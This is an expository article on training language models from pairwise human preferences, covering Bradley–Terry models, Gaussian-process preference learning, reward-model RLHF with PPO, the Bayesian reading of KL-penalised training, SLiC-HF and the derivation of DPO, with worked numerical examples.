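# Bayesian and contrastive methods for training language models on pairwise human preferences

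## Learning from comparisons before 2023

Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. This teaches them which text is likely, but likely text can still be false, offensive or unhelpful. Developers therefore train them further on human judgements, most often pairwise comparisons. A pairwise comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred (the chosen response) and which they did not (the rejected response).

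The standard way to learn from pairwise comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model. This method trains a second network, the reward model, on the comparisons to give every response a numerical score, then trains the language model by trial and error to write responses that score well. Contrastive methods omit the reward model and train the language model directly to give chosen responses more probability relative to rejected ones. Bayesian methods address a different problem, that a reward model gives a single best guess at what people prefer without showing how reliable the guess is. They instead keep a probability distribution over possible preferences. Both contrastive and Bayesian methods took most of their mathematics from work done before 2023.

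In that work, the *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt; π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. A response with probability 0.2 has log-probability −1.61, in natural logarithms. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the fixed model that preference training starts from, and the policy should not drift far from it. A *prior* is the probability distribution over an unknown quantity before the data are observed, and the *posterior* is the distribution after Bayes' rule has combined the prior with the data.

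### Comparisons instead of scores

*Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) describes two problems with asking people to rate responses on a numerical scale. Annotators interpret the scale differently, so one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, and the same person rates inconsistently over time. Pairwise comparisons don't need a scale, and the paper cites earlier findings that they can also be quicker to give and more accurate than ratings.

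Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also chose comparisons, but they started from a different problem. They wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. A person who cannot demonstrate a backflip with a robot's joints can still say which of two attempts looks more like one. In some of their domains, people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

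A drawback of comparisons is that each one carries little information. It shows which response someone prefers, but not by how much. Estimating the size of the difference takes many comparisons and a statistical model of how people choose.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Nearly all the work on language models uses the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r(x, y) and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

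$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the preference model to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

If a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with scores 0, 1 and 2, then C beats B and B beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.73 each, and C beats A with probability σ(2) = 0.88.

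Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, shows that each comparison changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite outcome. The model gives C a 0.73 probability of beating B, so if C wins, C's score rises and B's falls in proportion to the remaining 0.27. If B wins, the scores move in the other direction, in proportion to 0.73.

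As a model of human judgment, that formula assumes that each response has one score, whatever it is compared with, and that the noise in people's choices depends only on the difference between scores. A pair scored 0 and 1 is therefore exactly as hard to judge as a pair scored 9 and 10, even if the first pair are one-line greetings and the second are long technical answers. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons determine scores only up to a shift, and implementers have to set the zero point by convention.

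The model also rules out cycles, because log-odds add. If C is 1 ahead of B and B is 1 ahead of A, then C must be 2 ahead of A. If people usually prefer A to C, no three scores can fit all three results. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists this as one way the assumptions fail in practice, since human preferences form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons.

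Finally, the score ignores who made each judgment, which treats annotators as interchangeable. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that its researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time on which of two summaries was better. Random noise alone would produce this rate if each researcher independently picked the first summary with probability 0.84. Consistent disagreement would produce the same rate if 84% of researchers always picked the first summary and 16% always picked the second. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the variation is random noise, but the agreement rate alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

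Christiano and colleagues added to the plain formula a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Without this change, the chance of an error approaches zero as the score gap grows, but tired or careless people make mistakes even on easy pairs. In the three-response example, the change lowers C's probability of beating B from 0.73 to 0.71. It also caps any response's probability of winning at 0.95.

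### Gaussian-process preference learning

A Bayesian treatment of the same problem predates all of this work on neural networks. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) assumed that each item has a hidden score and inferred a joint posterior over all the scores.

Their prior is a Gaussian process. Before any comparison, the scores of the n items follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and the covariance between two scores depends on how similar the items' features are. Items that look alike probably have similar scores, so a judgement about one also says something about its neighbours. The likelihood comes from imagining that the judge sees each score with Gaussian noise of variance σ_n² added and picks the larger:

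$$P(v \succ u) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(v)-f(u)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_n}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and this form is called the probit model. Its curve has nearly the same S shape as the logistic curve, but a score difference of 1 corresponds to a somewhat different probability in each.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior with no closed form, so Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation. They first found the scores that maximize the posterior. Because this problem is convex, any local maximum is also the global one. They then measured the curvature of the log-posterior there and replaced the true posterior with a Gaussian that has the same centre and curvature. A sharper peak means that the data determine the scores more precisely.

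The uncertainty feeds into predictions. In the simplified units that Simpson and Gurevych use, the probability that a beats b is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat f_a-\hat f_b}{\sqrt{1+C_{aa}+C_{bb}-2C_{ab}}}\right)$$

where the hats mark posterior means and C is the posterior covariance. Suppose a's estimated score is 1 higher than b's. If both scores are certain, a wins with probability 0.84. If each has a variance of 4 and their errors are unrelated, the same estimated gap gives only 0.63. A point estimate would report 0.84 in both cases.

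The method worked well on the small datasets used at the time. Chu and Ghahramani tested it against a support vector machine adapted to preferences, using five datasets with 100 to 1,000 training pairs each. The Gaussian process made significantly fewer errors on three of them. On a computer hardware dataset, for example, it got 12.1% of unseen comparisons wrong, while the support vector machine got 15.3% wrong.

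The method scaled poorly because its computation involves an n × n matrix and takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of distinct items. Later papers, such as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025), often describe the computation as cubic in the number of comparisons instead. The difference matters when people compare the same few items repeatedly. In a test on 201 documents, Chu and Ghahramani found that adding more pairs hardly changed the running time. In language-model data, the number of items usually grows with the number of comparisons, because most comparisons involve newly sampled responses.

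The dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released has 64,832 comparisons, or about 130,000 items if no summary appeared twice. The covariance matrix alone would fill about 134 gigabytes in double precision, and the cubic step would take roughly 270 million times as much computation as in the 201-document test. Cercola and colleagues' Gaussian-process baseline ran out of memory much sooner, after 650 queries on a ten-dimensional test function, on an ordinary machine with 13 gigabytes of memory.

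Simpson and Gurevych made Gaussian-process preference learning practical for larger datasets by approximating the posterior with a limited set of reference points and updating it on small random subsets of the data. The memory and the time per step then no longer depended on the size of the dataset. They applied the method to judgements of how convincing written arguments are, with thousands of annotators and items. But a Gaussian process of this kind still relies on features that someone supplies in advance. Much of the appeal of a large network is that it learns its own features for telling a good answer from a bad one, and Gaussian-process methods could not do this at the size of a language model without heavy computation.

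This line of work also relaxed the assumption that each item has a single score. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* generalises Chu and Ghahramani's model to represent cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes models for people who cannot discern small differences and models with several conflicting utilities.

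### Reward-model RLHF, stage by stage

The method that did scale kept the Bradley–Terry likelihood but dropped the posterior. The 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to collect more predicted reward. The system cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. Supervised learning fitted the reward network to all the judgements so far. The person could also call two clips equal, which counted as half a preference for each, or incomparable, in which case the system discarded the pair.

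The agent learned most of the tasks using fifteen minutes to five hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. Collecting the judgements online, on the current policy's behaviour, stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Christiano and colleagues tried to account for uncertainty, as Bayesian methods do. They trained several reward networks on resampled data and asked people to judge the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation to uncertainty, and choosing pairs this way made the results worse in some tasks.

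Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, using models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Their procedure is close to what later work treats as standard. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training the pre-trained model to imitate human-written summaries. The fine-tuned model served as both the starting policy and the reference policy.

Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons by showing labelers a post and two summaries and asking them to pick the better summary. The summaries came from the current policy, the starting policy, the original human authors and various baselines. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers had rated the resulting summaries highly but researchers had not. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers closely and gave them regular feedback, and the labelers came to agree with the researchers 77% of the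 time.

The reward model is a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over the comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Afterwards, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which fixes the free constant. From the Gaussian-process perspective, this stage looks for the peak of a posterior without computing how wide the peak is. The Stanford slides show that the link is exact in one common case, where a squared penalty on the parameters during training is equivalent to a Gaussian prior and the trained parameters are the most probable ones.

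The last stage trains the policy against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The policy generates a batch of summaries, and the reward model scores each completed summary. Another network, the value function, predicts the final score from a partly written summary. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a higher score than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to a lower one. It also limits how far a single batch can change these probabilities, because an estimate from a few samples is unreliable and a large update based on a bad estimate can ruin the policy.

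The policy does not maximise the reward model's score alone. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here R, r, π and π_ref all refer to the same prompt x and response y.

They gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. PPO's own limit only restricts how far each step moves from the previous one, so the policy could still drift any distance over many steps.

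People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the gain came from length, since the trained policies wrote longer summaries and labelers tended to like them. Controlling for length reduced the preference rate by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

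In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach from summarisation to following instructions in general, with the InstructGPT models. Raheja and Pochhi describe the pipeline that became standard: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, training a reward model on comparisons, and PPO with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. They also report that practitioners dislike PPO because it is unstable, needs careful tuning, and keeps several large models in memory at once (in the set-up of Stiennon and colleagues, a policy, a reference policy, a reward model and a value function). Another objection is that the reward model is only a proxy for quality. When a policy is optimised too hard against it, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

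### The KL-penalised objective and its solution

Averaged over the responses that the policy produces, the penalised reward becomes the objective of reward-model RLHF:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy considered unlikely. β sets how much reward offsets one unit of divergence.

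This objective has an exact solution. Writing both terms as one sum and taking out −β gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution and fails only in that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

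Substituting this back in, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique optimal policy. Its probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

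The three responses from earlier have rewards 0, 1 and 2. In this example, the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products sum to Z = 2.79, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. C was the reference policy's least likely response and is now the most likely, but A keeps almost a fifth of the probability. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39, which is worse than the unchanged reference policy's 0.70. The optimal policy's net is 1.03.

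At the optimum, the penalised reward R is the same for every response. C has a reward of 2, from which the penalty subtracts 0.97 because the policy has raised C's probability. A has a reward of 0, to which the penalty term adds 1.03 because the policy has lowered A's probability. R is 1.03 for all three responses, so there is no gain from shifting probability from one to another.

The probabilities of the three responses depend strongly on β. At β = 2 they are nearly equal, at 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. At β = 0.5 the probability of C is 0.80, and at β = 0.1 it is nearly 1. Adding a constant to all three rewards does not change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in Z. It is therefore harmless here that Bradley–Terry scores are determined only up to an additive constant.

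The optimal policy's probabilities can differ from the preference probabilities. People choose C over B 73% of the time, but when the optimal policy answers with either B or C, it answers C 64% of the time, because the reference policy favours B. The two figures would agree if β were 1 and the reference policy gave B and C equal probability.

The solution takes a minute to work out on paper for three responses, but computing it for real text is infeasible because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible summaries of up to 48 tokens. PPO moves towards π* without computing it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, eliminates Z in a different way.

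### KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a starting distribution by a factor measuring how well each possibility fits some evidence, then divides by a constant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula should be understood this way, with the reference policy as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the likelihood and the optimal policy as the posterior.

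Korbak and colleagues make the likelihood a real probability by shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. They then define an event, "this response is optimal", which has probability exp(r) given a response with shifted reward r. In the example, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities of being optimal become 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Conditioning the reference policy on that event gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 again. When a posterior is too complicated to write down, the usual Bayesian approach is to search a family of simpler distributions for the closest one, a technique called variational inference. It does this by maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence, and Korbak and colleagues show that this bound is the KL-penalised objective.

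The equivalence was already known in the literature on control as inference, according to *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which proves it again with β kept in and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference in general. Korbak and colleagues added the claim that, when a language model is trained without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward perfectly records human preferences. They call this distribution collapse and cite cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made a model's output less fluent and varied. On their account, the penalty turns the task from a search for the single best response into the updating of a distribution.

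This view is useful in practice because it separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it, such as variational inference or sampling. In the example, one can draw responses from the reference policy and keep each with a probability equal to its probability of being optimal. About 38% of the draws are kept, in the proportions 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and no training is needed. The separation also makes failures easier to diagnose, because either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

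Korbak and colleagues also ask whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for language models. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without a divergence penalty, while a method called generative distributional control, which minimises a slightly different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They therefore attribute the results to the divergence. The argument is good as an account of the optimum but weaker as an account of training in practice, because actual runs stop long before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but observes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing training settings and does not explain why reward in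 one set of experiments rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

The word "posterior" now has two meanings. For Chu and Ghahramani, it is a distribution over *scores*, which measures how sure one can be that C deserves a 2. For Korbak and colleagues, it is a distribution over *responses*, calculated with the scores taken as given. If C's score of 2 were based on three comparisons, a Gaussian process would give it a wide spread, and with three thousand the spread would be narrow. The KL-penalised optimum gives C a probability of 0.53 in both cases. A keeps a probability of 0.18 because the reference policy favoured it and β = 1 penalises departures from that policy, not because there is doubt about whether A is worse. A developer can therefore accept the Bayesian reading of RLHF and still have a reward model that is confidently wrong about C, without the training procedure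 detecting the error.

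## Training the model directly on comparisons, 2023

In reward-model RLHF, the policy learns only from the reward model's scores, not directly from the comparisons. Two papers from May 2023 used contrastive losses to train the policy directly on the pairs of responses. SLiC-HF adapted a loss from research on summarisation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) derived its loss from the formula for the optimal policy.

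### Ranking losses for summarisation

Supervised fine-tuning for summarisation usually raises the probability of one human-written reference summary per document. It never compares two imperfect summaries, so the model may not give the better one a higher probability. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on news articles with BART, a pre-trained language model. BART generated several candidate summaries of each article, and the researchers picked the best and worst by ROUGE, a score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. BART gave the best candidate a higher probability than the worst only 54.8% of the time, barely above chance.

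BRIO's remedy is a margin ranking loss. It sorts the candidates from the highest ROUGE score to the lowest, and for each pair in which S_i ranks above S_j it adds

$$\max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

Here f is a summary's log-probability divided by a power of its length, which offsets the lower probabilities of longer texts. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better candidate leads by (j − i)λ, a margin that grows with the distance between the two in the ranking. After this training, the model gave the better candidate the higher probability 79.6% of the time. On the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, the single-word version of ROUGE rose from 44.3 to 47.8. A model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, so Liu and colleagues kept the ordinary fine-tuning loss alongside it.

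Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, called their version sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC. They generated candidates once from the fine-tuned model and ranked them by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched that of the reference. Of the four losses they tried, the simplest did best. It compares two candidates and penalizes the model unless the better one's log-probability exceeds the worse one's by a fixed margin. This loss improved ROUGE by an average of 4.3% over the fine-tuned model, compared with 3.5% for BRIO's list-wise loss. The process runs offline, without the repeated sampling that reinforcement learning needs. But both BRIO and SLiC rank summaries by their resemblance to the reference, and people often prefer a good model's summary to the reference itself.

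### SLiC-HF

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced resemblance with human preference. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"), their loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w\mid x) + \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

The first term is zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by at least the margin δ, set to 1 in the paper. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a target summary, which is either human-written or the best of the model's own samples. This term replaces the KL penalty, keeping the policy close to where it started without requiring a copy of the reference policy in memory.

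In the three-response example, the policy starts with probability 0.2 on C and 0.3 on B. If a person prefers C, the first term begins at 1.41 and reaches zero when C is 2.72 times as probable as B, after which the pair has no effect. The strength of the preference does not affect where training stops, because the comparisons determine only which response should be more probable and the margin sets the ratio. The average of the first term is lowest at the same ratio whether people prefer C to B in 55% of comparisons or in 99%.

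Zhao and colleagues tested two versions on the Reddit summarisation task of Stiennon and colleagues. The direct version trained directly on the 64,000 human comparisons, although other models had written the summaries. The sample-and-rank version dropped reinforcement learning but still depended on a learned judge, an 11-billion-parameter ranking model first trained to predict which of two summaries of a post was better. This model matched the human label on 73.2% of held-out comparisons, about two points more than a reward model that scored one summary at a time. The policy then wrote eight summaries of each post, and the ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament. Each of the seven matches supplied a chosen and a rejected summary for training.

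The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model. The table gives the average length of its summaries and how often the ranking model placed them above the human-written references.

| Training | Words per summary | Preferred to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further fine-tuning on chosen summaries | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
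| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | 38.0 | 86.2% |

Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone gained less than seven points, and adding the contrast with the rejected ones gained 38, so the rejected summaries seem to carry much of the useful information. The sizes of these gains are less trustworthy than their order, because the ranking model that judged the results had also picked the training pairs for the sample-and-rank version and the stopping point for the direct version. The SLiC-HF summaries were also much longer than the references, which averaged 27 words. In the direct version, the summaries kept getting longer throughout training. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar summaries from other models were the cause.

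"SLiC-HF: Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback" compared its method with RLHF using summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released from their 6-billion-parameter PPO policy, because building a good PPO system is difficult. Crowdworkers chose between these and the SLiC-HF summaries. They preferred SLiC-HF 66% to 34% when it was trained with the ranking model. When the ordinary reward model was used to judge training pairs, they preferred it 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were about four to five words longer, and after controlling for length the two systems were about equal. The fine-tuned T5 model that SLiC-HF started from also had a 56% to 44% lead over the fine-tuned model that PPO started from, again not significant. With the same kind of reward model, the contrastive loss therefore improved on its starting point about as much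 as PPO had.

SLiC-HF more clearly reduced the computing needed for training. It keeps one network in memory during training, while PPO keeps four. Both methods sampled around a million summaries, but SLiC-HF can sample them all in parallel before training, while PPO has to sample them in small batches as the policy changes.

Several other groups published similar losses within a few months, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) compare in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback) uses a reward model to order several responses and applies a ranking loss with no margin to their length-normalised log-probabilities. PRO (preference ranking optimization) replaces the margin with a softmax over the whole ranking. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) objected that SLiC and RRHF lacked a theoretical account. Each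 loss makes the better response more probable, but none follows from a stated model of how people choose or from an objective that the finished policy should maximise, whereas DPO follows from both.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the same KL-penalised objective as reward-model RLHF. The optimal policy π* for that objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). The usual way to read this formula is from reward to policy, and in that direction it is useless for real text, since nobody can compute Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues read it from policy to reward. Taking logarithms gives

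$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is β times the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. It depends on the response, and an ordinary language model can compute it. The second is still out of reach, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses nothing except the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

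$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This equation gives the probability of a human choice in terms of the optimal policy, with no reward function left in it. The optimal policy is unknown, so the last step puts the trainable policy π in its place and adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The DPO loss on one comparison is therefore

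$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is the loss used to train a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. This quantity, called the implicit reward, is positive for a response that training has made more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative for one that training has made less probable.

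Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, because the policy and the reference policy each process both responses. Training involves no sampling and no value function. The reference policy never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once before training and then unload it. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this halves peak memory.

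### The three-response example

At the example's optimal policy, with β = 1, the implicit rewards are as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 2 |

Every implicit reward is 1.03 below the true one, and 1.03 is log Z. The gaps between responses are the same in both columns.

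Suppose a person preferred C to B. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss in any DPO run that begins at the reference policy. At the optimal policy, the implicit reward of C is exactly 1 higher than that of B, and the loss on the pair is 0.313. The model then predicts that C wins with probability σ(1) = 0.73, which is the true rate.

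The policy stays at a gap of 1 only if the data include the comparisons that B won. If 73% of the labels favour C and 27% favour B, the average loss is 0.693 at a gap of 0, 0.582 at a gap of 1 and 0.665 at a gap of 2, so 1 is the best value. If every label favours C, there is no best value:

| Implicit-reward gap | Probability of C divided by that of B | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
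| 0 | 0.67 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 14,684 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The loss keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, while B's share relative to C shrinks towards zero. With a larger β, the same gap corresponds to a smaller change in probabilities, but the gap still has no finite limit. Unanimous labels are the normal case, since preference datasets mostly contain each pair once, with one label. A reward model fitted to the same labels also has an infinite best-fitting score gap. But its scores are finite once developers stop training it, and the KL penalty in the next stage then keeps the policy at a finite distance from the reference. DPO has only one stage, so how far the policy moves has to be limited by early stopping, a low learning rate and the need to fit many different pairs with one set of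 weights. Later losses such as IPO give the gap a finite target.

### What the gradient does

Differentiating the loss shows how a single comparison changes the policy. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward,

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Training moves the model's parameters against this gradient, so the bracketed term raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected response's. The weight in front is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the rejected response winning. It starts at 0.5. If the policy ranks the pair correctly with a reward gap of 1, the weight falls to 0.27, and if it ranks the pair the wrong way round by the same amount, the weight is 0.73. The policy therefore changes most on comparisons it gets badly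 wrong and hardly at all on those it has already learned. With mixed labels, where C wins 73% of the comparisons and B wins 27%, the pushes balance at a gap of 1 in C's favor, because C's wins then have weight 0.27 and B's have weight 0.73.

The weight proved necessary in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried an older method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On Reddit summaries it produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times in a row. A log-probability can fall without limit, so a constant push against rejected responses never ends, and it damages the model's general ability to write. SLiC-HF avoids the problem by pushing at full strength until the margin is reached and then stopping, while DPO reduces the push gradually.

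### The policy as a reward model

The DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, which Rafailov and colleagues meant as a mathematical claim. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, since such a shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. They prove that every class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability. In the example, the class contains the rewards 0, 1 and 2, the rewards 10, 11 and 12, and so on. The only set in that class with the required form is −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97.

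In principle, then, DPO can express any preference that a separate Bradley–Terry reward model can. Lambert writes that people often miss that DPO learns a reward model, because its loss seems to train only a policy. The proof covers all conceivable policies, but a real network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some of them. It also doesn't establish how well an implicit reward learned from limited data predicts choices between responses outside that data.

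The same analysis offers an explanation for PPO's instability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but without a baseline like this, PPO's gradient estimates can vary widely from one batch to the next. PPO systems approximate the baseline with a value function, which is hard to train, or with the score of a human-written response. The implicit reward is already normalised, so it needs no separate baseline.

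### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the sentiment task, the policy, GPT-2-large (about 770 million parameters), had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the experimenters could measure each method's reward exactly. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs in each set. Across 22 training runs with different settings, they plotted the average reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. Because the classifier always labelled the more positive text as better, the labels were unanimous. The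 DPO loss has no minimum for such labels, but the method still worked well over the length of these runs.

The summarisation task, often called TL;DR, used the Reddit posts and human comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 judged each summary against the human-written reference. The experimenters varied the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. At that setting DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO won 57%, which was PPO's best result. PPO's results got much worse as the temperature rose, falling to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's held up better.

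The two policies then summarised news articles from CNN/DailyMail without further training. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%.

The dialogue task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a chosen and a rejected reply. No fine-tuned starting model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by training Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies. GPT-4 compared each method's replies with the chosen replies in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen replies. It matched or exceeded best-of-128 sampling, in which a reward model selects the best of 128 generated replies.

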